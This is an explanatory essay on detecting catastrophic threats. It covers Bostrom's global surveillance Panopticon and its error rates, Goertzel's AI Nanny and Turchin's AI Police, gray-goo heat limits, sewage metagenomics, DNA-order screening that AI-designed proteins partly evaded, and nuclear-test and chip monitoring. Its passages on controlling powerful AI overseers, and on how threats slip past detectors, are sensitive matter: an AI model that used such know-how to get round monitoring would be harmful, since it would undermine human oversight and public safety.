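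Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world economic output if it cost about $140 per person per year, or about 38 cents a day to record, send and interpret each person's life. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what the equipment cost when he wrote.

The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2019 at $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The bill comes to 1.2% of output at market rates and 0.8% at purchasing power parity, so Bostrom's claim was true in 2019 only on the second measure. Market rates are probably the fairer test for cameras and servers, because countries buy them on world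 markets.

Economic growth and inflation have since made the claim easier to support. The system would cost $1.15 trillion for 8.2 billion people, which is 0.9% of the world output the IMF projects for 2026 at market rates and 0.5% at purchasing power parity. This assumes the price stays at $140 per person while other prices rise. Bostrom adds that the system might save money by preventing a lot of ordinary crime.

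### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, or 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the AI wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each day, the officers will receive 820,000 daily false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 100, they will receive 82 million.

An officer who spends ten minutes on each alert can review 48 in an eight-hour shift. The lower rate would need about 17,000 officers on duty each day, and the higher rate about 1.7 million. At $100 a shift, the larger force would cost about $62 billion a year, a small part of the $1.15 trillion budget. False alarms would burden the people wearing the tags more than the budget. An average person would set off one every 27 years at the lower rate of one in 10,000 a day, but three or four a year at the higher rate of one in 100.

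Even at the lower rate, there would be 820,000 false alerts a day. If each plotter did one suspicious thing a year, there would be about 22 genuine alerts a day, or one for every 36,500 false ones. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard, the officers would have to clear all but about one in 365 of the innocent people the AI flagged.

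In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymous recording to 100 random people and forward it to the authorities if at least ten of them found it suspicious. Suppose that each reviewer recognizes a real plot only 20% of the time and wrongly suspects an innocent person 5% of the time. If the reviewers judge independently, the system would forward 99.8% of real plots and only about 3% of innocent recordings. That would reduce 820,000 false alarms a day to about 23,000. It would take 82 million reviews a day, or about one per person on Earth every hundred days. The method fails if recognizing a plot takes expertise in chemistry and too few of the reviewers have it.

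Missed plotters are a harder problem. A system that misses only 1% of the 8,200 would leave 82 free to act. If each could destroy a city, civilization might survive, though with terrible losses. If any one of them could destroy civilization, a 1% miss rate would be useless. The chance that at least one plotter gets through, when the system misses each with independent probability m, is

1 − (1 − m)^8,200.

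To keep this under 1%, m must be at most about 1.2 in a million. If a similar number of new plotters appeared every year, even a 1% annual risk would add up to a 63% chance of disaster over a century.

A mediocre detector could be good enough against a long plot because it has many chances to notice it. If a plot takes 20 days and the system has an independent 50% chance of noticing it each day, the chance of missing it every day is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But a plotter who finds a way to hide on the first day will probably hide the same way on the other 19, so the daily chances will not be independent. The system might even help the plotter practice, because when an officer asks for an explanation through the tag, the wearer learns which actions set off the alarm.

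A surveillance system would also miss plotters in places it didn't cover. If a country of 82 million people refused to take part, it would contain about 82 plotters under the same assumptions, as many as a 1% miss rate would leave free. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate controls, including a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy. A worldwide system would therefore depend at least as much on power over governments as on the quality of its AI.

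### Knowing what to look for

Someone has to specify which activities the classifier should flag as dangerous. In Bostrom's alternative history, a system whose designers didn't know about the glass-and-battery bomb could record someone building one in perfect detail and raise no alarm. Detection may take only modest intelligence, but someone must first anticipate every technology that could destroy civilization.

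Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result in a scientific journal, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond. They could respond in time if the cameras and police were already in place, because they would only have to add the new method to the list of suspicious activities. In this case the defender does not have to be a better scientist than the attacker, as long as it reads the same blog and acts faster.

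In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment in *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for starting much earlier. Bostrom treats invention as a largely random draw from an urn, while Ćirković would first look inside for the black balls. Researchers would map possible technologies, much as the "tech tree" in a strategy game shows which inventions lead to which others. They could then examine each branch for danger and decide whether to suppress it. The methods would include expert surveys, patent analysis, and exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows long before anyone can build it.

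Ćirković uses the example of a car mechanic to answer those who think the task is too complex. A car has tens of thousands of parts, and no mechanic knows the specification of each one. A good mechanic can repair the car with a simplified picture of how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković also lists confident predictions that proved wrong, such as the philosopher Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of.

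The analogy helps less with undiscovered technologies than with known ones, because engineers designed the car and mechanics have seen thousands like it break down. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a danger that no such map would show. On an imagined planet, the atmosphere is carbon dioxide and the sand is made of magnesium grains thinly coated in magnesium oxide. The atmosphere would smother ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a person with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and then it would be trivial to do. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet is just an illustration.

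Nielsen calls simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods of this kind "recipes for ruin". Expertise in a neighboring field may not help anyone foresee them. Admiral William Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, yet he predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also argues that there are far too many possible technologies to explore them all.

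Neither the defender nor the attackers can explore every possible recipe for an attack, so the defender only needs to find each dangerous recipe before a plotter does. That is easiest when plotters copy published science, because the defender can read the same publications. It is much harder if a plotter, perhaps with a very capable AI, can discover something that nobody has published. The defender would then have to be about as good at discovery as the plotter, or treat any unfamiliar activity as suspicious. The second policy would require less intelligence but would cause many more false alarms, mostly about inventors, artists and people with odd hobbies.

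A map of dangerous technologies could itself also be dangerous. Nielsen tells how Ted Taylor, a nuclear weapons designer, told an interviewer that a crude bomb could be made very simply but refused to explain how. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Just knowing that a recipe exists may make it much easier to find. The Panopticon would have to share at least some of this knowledge with its officers. If one person in a million is a plotter, a force of 1.7 million would include one or two on average.

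### Two kinds of AI nanny

A tag worn around the neck records people, so it would miss an AI that attacks through the internet without human help. Goertzel and Turchin wanted their protective systems to deal with dangerous AI as well as dangerous people, but they disagree about whether such a system should be more intelligent than the people it watches.

*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes Goertzel's Nanny as "mildly superhuman", which may mislead. His earlier essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), suggested that the Nanny might be as far above people as people are above apes. He would program it to stop the development of technologies that threatened its work, and to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its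 intelligence, and after at most 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel asks how the Nanny would recognize a new technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, and answers that the Nanny would be like a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. This is close to the superiority claim, since the Nanny anticipates new dangers by being cleverer than everyone who might create them. The comparison works only while no inventor has help from an AI as capable as the Nanny. A commenter on the essay expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, in which case the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel accepts that his argument about the Nanny's goals would change if someone evaded its defenses and built a serious competitor.

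*Nanny AI* cites an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel disagrees, because an AI that keeps its intelligence roughly fixed does not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesign. But he admits that he has no perfect way to specify those goals, and that people might notice a fatal flaw after switching the Nanny on and be unable to undo it. He thinks the project could still be better than the alternatives.

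Turchin describes a narrow-AI alternative that would get its power from data and resources. A nuclear superpower's intelligence agency would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, for example by learning all their military secrets while protecting its own. It would then set up a worldwide "AI Police" to look for signs of unauthorized AI research, biological attacks and other threats. Turchin presents this as the logical plan for a hypothetical rational agent and does not recommend it. He warns that it would amount to starting a war against the whole world, and he would prefer countries to cooperate through the United Nations.

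According to Turchin, the AI Police would do the same work as existing intelligence agencies, but without their blind spots. He doubts that a centralized system could achieve this, because such systems often have a blind spot at their own center, and suggests that a decentralized one might do better. More fundamentally, he thinks a world government without advanced AI might be unable to foresee new dangers, but if it developed such AI, it would again have to keep that AI under control.

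Narrow AI could therefore do much of the detection, but not the open-ended job of working out what to detect. One possible compromise is to separate the two jobs. A more capable AI could study possible threats without any connection to cameras, robots or police, and human experts could decide which of its warnings to add to the watch list. These experts would still have to judge warnings they might not fully understand.

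### Abuse and permanent tyranny

The Panopticon's AI might be passively safe, since a program that labels hand movements doesn't make plans. The danger would come from the people in charge of it. They could train a classifier that recognizes bomb workshops to recognize strike meetings too, and send the same officers and drones to break them up.

Bostrom concedes much of this. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew everything they did was recorded might become guarded and bland. A world government would add a single point of failure. If followers of a pernicious ideology captured it, they might never permit an experiment that could show people a better way to live. Dictatorships have often ended through revolts or foreign wars. A worldwide one with a working Panopticon would have no foreign enemies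 and would detect every revolt in advance, so it might last indefinitely.

The system would take years to build, so one option is to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use it. He argues that a careful project in calm times might still lower the overall risk of tyranny if the alternative was a project rushed through in a panic after an attack. He also mentions a more limited version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. That would spare most people, but it would protect only against plotters the authorities had already listed.

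Ćirković fears that surveillance would create more plotters, because totalitarian rule might drive people into the apocalyptic residual. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing potential attackers. A novel is weak evidence for how common this effect would be, and by Bostrom's reasoning a modest change in the number of plotters would matter little without surveillance, but more if surveillance were nearly perfect. With a miss rate of 1.2 in a million, doubling the plotters from 8,200 to 16,400 would raise the risk of disaster from about 1% to about 2%.

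Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency" could make surveillance harder to abuse. A system would operate only if several independent parties gave permission, and it would show each official only the information needed for a legitimate decision. Nielsen has a similar aim, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He wants very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that a system would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency hold far more information than the East German secret police did but seem to have done much less harm. He also thinks there should be plenty of room for improvement, because governments have built most surveillance systems with little outside oversight.

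But Apple cannot arrest its customers, whereas the Panopticon would exist to send police to people's doors. Safeguards could also slow it down. If five independent bodies had to approve each intervention, a would-be tyrant would need to corrupt all five to abuse the system, but a plotter could block an intervention by corrupting or delaying just one. The police could wait for all five approvals if an attack took a year to prepare. If it took only an afternoon, they might have to act before getting approval, which would remove much of the protection against abuse.

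## Threats that copy themselves

A person building a bomb might do only one or two things that look suspicious, so a camera has few chances to catch them. A pathogen or a self-replicating machine has to copy itself billions of times before it can threaten civilization. Every copy uses up material, gives off heat and leaves traces, however clever the designer was. A defender can look for that growth without understanding how the attack works.

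### Active shields

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a defense against self-copying threats in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom with microscopic machines. He thought some of these machines could copy themselves from whatever they found around them. He warned that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

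Drexler's defense was an "active shield", an automated system of tiny machines that would protect the environment much as white blood cells protect the body. Ordinary machines have to cope with nature and clumsy users, but he required the shield to cope with everything that intelligent opponents could design and build with the technology of the time. He thought engineers could prepare for this by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory, inventing attackers and improving the shield until it reliably won.

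This comes close to the superiority claim, but only for anticipating attacks. The engineers have to think of attacks before their enemies do, but the shield only has to apply what they learned. Similarly, white blood cells kill bacteria without understanding chemistry, including bacteria that no biologist has described.

The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in *Wired* in 2000 that a shield against replicators would be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. A false positive from a planet-wide shield could be as bad as an attack. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* suggests building the shield from many components that watch one another, so that if one goes rogue, the rest can gather enough force to stop it. It also warns that catching people while they prepare an attack with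 biotechnology or nanotechnology would require almost unimaginable surveillance, because the work happens at the molecular scale, in small laboratories with general-purpose equipment. Replicators are much easier to notice once they are loose and multiplying.

### The heat of fast replicators

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how fast gray goo, or self-copying nanomachines, could spread by eating the environment ("ecophagy"). Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited it, one such machine could turn the world's living matter into replicators in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry replicators around the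 world from a single release, but an attacker who released them at ten thousand sites could cut that to six hours.

Heat is much harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery they built. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer, so faster replicators mean a hotter planet. He calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere:

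t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

E is the waste heat, about 5 × 10²³ joules. R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, and ε and σ are constants that describe how well the surface radiates. S is the heat arriving from the sun, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. At 285 kelvins, about 4°C above the starting temperature in this model, the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. The replicators can therefore release only about 10¹⁶ watts, and at that rate they need about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice a change of that size at once.

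| Average warming | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The attacker therefore has to choose between speed and concealment. Freitas concluded that fast replicators would show up on heat sensors before they had done much damage, and that slower ones would give the authorities months to respond. He recommended continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's whole surface by satellite, which would find hot spots well before the planet's average temperature changed.

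The last column of the table supports the best reply available to someone who believes the superiority claim. Drexler calculated that very efficient machines might in theory waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousand times less than Freitas assumed. A brilliant enough attacker could then finish in hours without warming the planet by more than 4°C. Freitas answered that nobody had a design for such machines, and that living things, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. A replicator that had to digest every kind of plant and animal would probably be even less efficient. The heat signal is therefore reliable against attackers of roughly foreseeable skill, but physics alone does not guarantee that it would reveal more skilled ones.

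The signal also comes late in the growth of the population. Freitas worked through a case in which replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds until they have warmed the planet by 19°C, then slow down to avoid further warming. They reach that limit at about 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of all living matter. If they could spread instantly, they would get there in less than two hours and then take about seven months to consume the rest of the biosphere, so most of the time for a response would come after the attack was already enormous.

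### Dust, plankton and replicators that stop copying

Freitas also considered replicators that would not start by eating living things. "Gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, feeding on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, before moving onto land. Instruments could detect them by the warmth of the water above the seabed once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, when they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Finding the machines themselves would be harder, because they would be only about as common as natural cells of a similar size in the bottom millimeter of water, and natural cells could outnumber them by many orders of magnitude if they drifted upward. "Gray lichens" would cover rocks and run on sunlight, taking about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life on land. Freitas thought regular soil samples would almost certainly reveal them.

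The most worrying of these scenarios is "gray dust", a cloud of solar-powered replicators that builds itself from gases in the air until it blocks out the sun. Freitas calculated that a single machine could multiply enough in 1.85 days to block 1% of sunlight, and that the dust would block nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. Weighing the dust in the air would give little warning, because at the 1% stage there would be less than a fiftieth as much gray dust as there is ordinary dust in the air of a Western industrial city.

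A much more sensitive detector would add only hours of warning against gray dust, because the dust grows exponentially. Freitas noted that monitors in computer-chip factories already counted individual dust particles, and that a more discriminating version might detect gray dust at a hundred-millionth of its full mass. Such a monitor would be a million times more sensitive than waiting for the dust to block 1% of sunlight, but it would extend the warning only from three and a half hours to about 14.

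Freitas proposed countering the dust with a fleet of machines that would drop through the atmosphere with microscopic nets. The fleet would weigh about 88,000 tonnes and take a day to sweep the air once. A day is longer than either warning time, but the dust could no longer grow exponentially once it had blocked the sun, and it would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The fleet could therefore catch up if it had been built beforehand.

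In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000), a programmer who took part in online discussions of nanotechnology, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities, but also raised several concerns. In a second message, Finney doubted that gray dust was possible. It would have to consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, while most large designs for molecular machines at the time also needed other elements. Nobody has since built anything close to the free-living replicators Drexler described.

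The heat argument is weakest against an attacker who wants to destroy life, not convert it into machines. Freitas expected such an attacker to let replicators multiply quietly to some critical number, then stop them copying and set them to destroy. The defender would have to find them while they were still multiplying. As an example of the surveillance this might take, Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic devices inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would occupy only about 1,000 cubic meters and use about 10 gigawatts of power, but no one knows how to build one.

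He thought the defender would still have some advantages during the quiet phase. It could prepare in advance, its machines would not have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. If a defensive machine needs a time d to disable a replicator, and a replicator needs a time r to copy itself, then defenders can hold the population steady when

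mass of defenders ≥ (d / r) × mass of replicators.

If a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and 10 seconds to disable, one tonne of defenders can hold back 100 tonnes of replicators. The defenders win by being quick and numerous, but Freitas assumed they would also be about as sophisticated as the attackers, so the defense still requires parity.

### Looking for whatever is growing

Pathogens are replicators that already exist, and they leave genetic material behind. People infected with a virus shed pieces of it into sewage, where laboratories can detect them. Most tests use PCR, which copies a chosen genetic sequence until there is enough of it to measure. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares this to using Ctrl-F to find a particular word. PCR is quick, cheap and sensitive, but it detects only the sequences that someone has chosen to look for.

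The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed metagenomic sequencing instead, in which a machine reads a large random selection of the DNA and RNA fragments in a sample, whatever organism they came from. A computer then divides the fragments into overlapping pieces of 30 to 40 genetic letters, called k-mers, and counts how often each one appears. It compares these counts with those from earlier samples taken at the same place and flags k-mers that have begun to increase exponentially.

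If the number of infected people doubles every three days, it grows about fivefold in a week, so a k-mer that appears three times in one week's sample should appear about 15 times in the next and 75 in the one after. Any single k-mer might increase by chance, and a program that tests a billion of them will raise about a thousand false alarms even if it is wrong only once in a million tests. But a virus with 30,000 letters in its genome contains nearly 30,000 overlapping k-mers, which all increase together. The program can join them into a longer sequence for a biologist to examine.

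The computer doesn't need to know what the virus does or who made it. That matters because there are many millions of virus species and scientists have not described most of them, as the professor of medicine Cooke notes in *Preparing for the unknown*. The consortium argued that a biological weapon could escape this method only if it had no genetic material that existing machines can read. This is too strong, because the fragments also have to reach the sample in large enough numbers. But the attacker's intelligence still counts for less here, because however a designer changes a virus's sequence, that sequence will become more common if the virus spreads.

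Someone still has to decide what an alarm means, because influenza grows exponentially every winter and a harmless microbe might bloom in the sewers after a warm week. Biologists can quickly dismiss a familiar virus, but they may need longer to work out whether an unknown one is dangerous. The consortium also proposed testing the system with "red teams", who would release known amounts of foreign DNA or RNA into the water without telling the sample collectors, whose pay would depend partly on whether they found it.

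### Checking DNA orders against a list

Screening DNA orders can stop an attack before anybody is ill, whereas sewage monitoring can detect a virus only after people have caught it. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, and many of these companies compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins before making it. If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order and the customer, and the company can refuse to fill it.

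However, the software can recognize only things that resemble entries on its list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested screening software on DNA for AI-designed versions of proteins of concern. Before an update, one of the programs flagged only 23% of the sequences. After the update, the programs flagged an average of 97% of the sequences most likely to function like the original proteins. The two figures cover different sets of sequences, so the improvement was slightly smaller than it looks, but still clearly substantial.

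This result is mixed evidence for the superiority claim. As the claim would lead us to expect, a list-based detector fell behind when the tools available to attackers improved. But the defenders then largely caught up with a software update, without needing a more capable AI than anyone else had. They could do this because they found the problem before an attacker used it. The remaining 3% also matters more than its size suggests if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, just as a nearly perfect Panopticon may still miss too many plotters.

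Unlike a list-based detector, a growth-based detector does not have to keep pace with the attacker's skill at design, but it raises its alarm late.

### From proposal to working system

The Nucleic Acid Observatory is now a working monitoring program, though far smaller than originally planned. It has been renamed SecureBio Detection after the nonprofit that runs it. According to *Nucleic Acid Observatory Updates April 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy gave it $3.03 million to increase its sewage sequencing to three large runs a week. By November, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) was sampling sewage at 31 sites in 19 cities and collecting 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week from volunteers. It pools the swabs before sequencing. Swabs contain fewer unrelated microbes than sewage does, and they are useful for detecting viruses that infect the nose but leave little trace in sewage.

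*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), a data release by a related network of laboratories, covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe how their company, Biobot, tried the method during the 2026 soccer World Cup, when an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and millions of traveling fans made a new virus more likely to arrive. The UK Health Security Agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026) reports that the agency has monitored sewage for polio for four years and is now spending £3 million to expand to a wide range of pathogens.

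The 2021 proposal was much bigger. The consortium estimated that a pilot covering all 328 US ports of entry and 378 river basins would cost $700 million a year. A full system that also covered major towns and most international airports would cost $5 billion to $15 billion, or about $15 to $45 per American, compared with the $140 per person that Bostrom assumed for the Panopticon. Sewage also mixes waste from so many people that nobody can identify an individual from it.

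How much protection the money buys depends on the method's sensitivity. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* announced a statistical study of this question. The study's preprint estimated how much of the genetic material in sewage comes from the COVID virus in a week when 1% of the local population catches it. The estimates ranged from about 4 fragments in ten billion to about 2.4 in ten million, depending on whose data the researchers used. Much of this 600-fold difference probably comes from sewer design and how each laboratory prepares its samples.

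Three of the program's large runs read about 75 billion fragments a week. If the program divided them equally among 31 sites, each site would get about 2.4 billion. In a week when 1% of people caught COVID, the program would find about 580 fragments of the virus at a site with the best preparation and about one at a site with the worst. One fragment could not show that anything was growing. Other viruses may be harder to find, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory has reported that cold viruses are harder to detect than the COVID virus.

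*Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) makes a similar point about sewage from aircraft. Detection can depend less on whom a program samples than on how much other microbes obscure the virus, even though air travelers seem an ideal group to sample because they carry new diseases between continents. Better laboratory chemistry might therefore help more than better analysis afterward.

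The analysis does not yet fully match the original idea. Part of the current system looks for "chimeras", in which a piece of a known virus is joined to a sequence that does not belong there. A chimera is a good sign of genetic engineering, but finding one relies on recognizing the virus. SecureBio reported in March 2026 that the search had slowed from seconds to hours as the data grew, and that engineers had cut it to a few minutes. The team wants the whole process to run without human intervention.

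### What ten times the sensitivity buys

An improvement in sensitivity translates into days of warning. Suppose that cases double every three days and a program raises the alarm when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease. If it becomes ten times as sensitive, it can raise the alarm at one person in 10,000. The number of doublings between these two points is log₂(10), or about 3.3, so the alarm comes about ten days earlier:

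3 days × log₂(10) ≈ 10 days.

In a country of 340 million people, 34,000 would have caught the disease by then instead of 340,000. Another tenfold improvement would gain another ten days. The sensitivity of sequencing depends on how many fragments the machine reads, so each tenfold improvement could cost about ten times as much as the one before, unless prices fall or the laboratory finds a way to concentrate the virus.

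An outbreak keeps growing at the same rate while a sample is processed, so if a laboratory takes a week to collect, ship and sequence it, cases grow fivefold. Cutting that week to a few hours would help almost as much as making the test five times as sensitive, and it might take only a faster courier and a sequencing machine in the right city. Sampling every two weeks instead of daily could let an outbreak grow 25-fold between samples.

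These are advantages of information and speed. More intelligence would not help with a sample that contains no fragment of the virus.

### Slow and symptomless pathogens

A disease that makes people ill within days will attract attention even without sequencing, because hospitals fill up. One that causes no symptoms for years could infect most of the world before a doctor noticed. People with untreated HIV typically stay fairly well for about ten years, and the virus had been spreading among people for decades when doctors first described AIDS, the disease it causes, in 1981.

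As with Freitas's replicators, slow growth gives defenders more time. Once one person in 1,000 has caught a disease, it takes about nine doublings to infect half the population. That is 27 days if cases double every three days, and about 18 months if they double every 60. The real times would be somewhat longer, because epidemics slow down as fewer uninfected people remain.

The time helps only if someone has noticed the growth, and slow growth is harder to notice. A virus that doubles every 60 days grows only about 8% a week. Ordinary changes in the weather, the sewers or the laboratory could hide this increase for months. A monitoring program would need a long, consistent record from each site to reliably distinguish real growth from these changes. Without such a program, a symptomless virus doubling every 60 days could in principle spread from one person to the whole world in about five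 and a half years, before most of the first victims knew they were ill.

Even a successful alarm would come too late for some people. If the program detects an incurable infection when one person in 1,000 has it, 340,000 Americans are already infected.

### Defenses that work on any germ

The most encouraging example of detecting a virus in sewage comes from the Israeli town of Rahat, where, according to the consortium, a monitoring program found poliovirus in 2013. Health workers quickly vaccinated the population and eliminated the virus before it paralyzed a single child. But doctors had already had a polio vaccine for more than half a century. Detecting a new virus does not provide a vaccine against it, and attackers do not have to wait for someone to develop one.

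In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a report for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that even a vaccine that arrived in 100 days would be too slow against a highly contagious virus deliberately released in several airports at once. He distinguishes "stealth" pandemics, which spread unnoticed as HIV did, from "wildfire" pandemics, which spread so fast and kill so many that the people who supply food, water and electricity stop going to work. His main answer to stealth pandemics is untargeted sequencing. For wildfire pandemics, he wants governments to prepare defenses that work whatever the germ, such as comfortable, highly protective respirators for essential workers and lamps that disinfect the air.

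These defenses do not have to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. For a disease with an R of 3, the threshold is two thirds. For one as contagious as measles, with an R of about 15, it is 93%. An attacker could make a defender's task harder by making a virus more contagious, but no change to its genes would help it through a filter that blocks particles of its size. Like boiling water, these measures cover a whole category of threats. They also fail outside it, so a respirator would do nothing about a disease that mosquitoes carry.

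The lamps use far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that damages airborne microbes but barely penetrates human skin. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus in an occupied room* (Buonanno et al., 2024) reports a test in a room where staff cleaned the cages of laboratory mice, chosen because its air naturally contained a mouse virus. The lamps reduced the amount of infectious virus by 99.8%.

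Cleaning the air in one room does not prevent infections caught elsewhere. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, installed ultraviolet appliances in Australian care homes and compared respiratory infections when they were on and off. They found no statistically significant difference in the main comparison, although a further analysis of weekly cases showed a reduction of about 12%. Residents also meet in rooms without lamps, which may partly explain why the results are very good in a single room but modest across a building.

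*Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (Loeb et al., 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear either ordinary medical masks or N95 respirators, which filter the air much better, while caring for patients with COVID. In the medical-mask group, 10.5% caught the disease, compared with 9.3% in the respirator group. The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit or a small harm from the respirators, and many of the workers probably caught COVID at home or in town, where they were not wearing the equipment. The results show that a good defense requires more than a good filter, but they do not show that better respirators would fail in a wildfire pandemic, when people would have a much stronger reason to wear them all day.

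Respirators and lamps also have to be in place early. If cases double every three days, a country that takes a month to make and deliver this equipment will have about a thousand times as many infections at delivery as it had when the alarm was raised.

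## Watching nuclear tests and computer chips

Replicators give off heat as they grow, and a spreading virus leaves more and more genetic material in the sewers. A nuclear explosion is even harder to hide, because instruments can detect its shock waves thousands of kilometers away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of these instruments. Their operators can detect a test without understanding the country's bomb design or knowing its plans. Some researchers want governments to monitor AI development similarly, by tracking the chips it needs.

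### The nuclear test monitors

According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, published by the organization that runs the network, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. About 90% of these are already working. The stations use four kinds of sensor:

| Sensor | Stations | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
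| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |

Seismic stations can show that something exploded, but not that it was nuclear. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* notes that 40 of the radionuclide stations can also detect noble gases. Some of these gases seep out of the rock after an underground nuclear test, and detecting them is good evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

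The network's designers wanted it to detect explosions of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere on Earth. It detected all six of the tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than a kiloton. It also picks up earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, meteor strikes and whale song, which analysts distinguish from explosions mainly by the depth of the source and the shape of the waves.

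A country can muffle a test, which raises the size of the smallest explosion that the network can reliably detect. But muffling takes a lot of digging, works less well for larger bombs, and may still let gas escape. A cleverer weapons designer might do better by not testing at all, because the network can only detect bombs that explode. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing that design in a full explosion.

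Detection also did not stop North Korea, which never signed the treaty, from testing. The treaty has not entered into force, so its inspectors cannot yet demand to visit a suspected test site. The monitors detected all six North Korean tests, and each time the response depended on what other governments were willing to do.

### Catching a forbidden training run

Seismometers can't detect the training of an advanced AI model, but training one has required thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Governments could therefore count new chips as they leave a few factories.

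Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could use this bottleneck to enforce rules on large training runs. The proposal has three parts:

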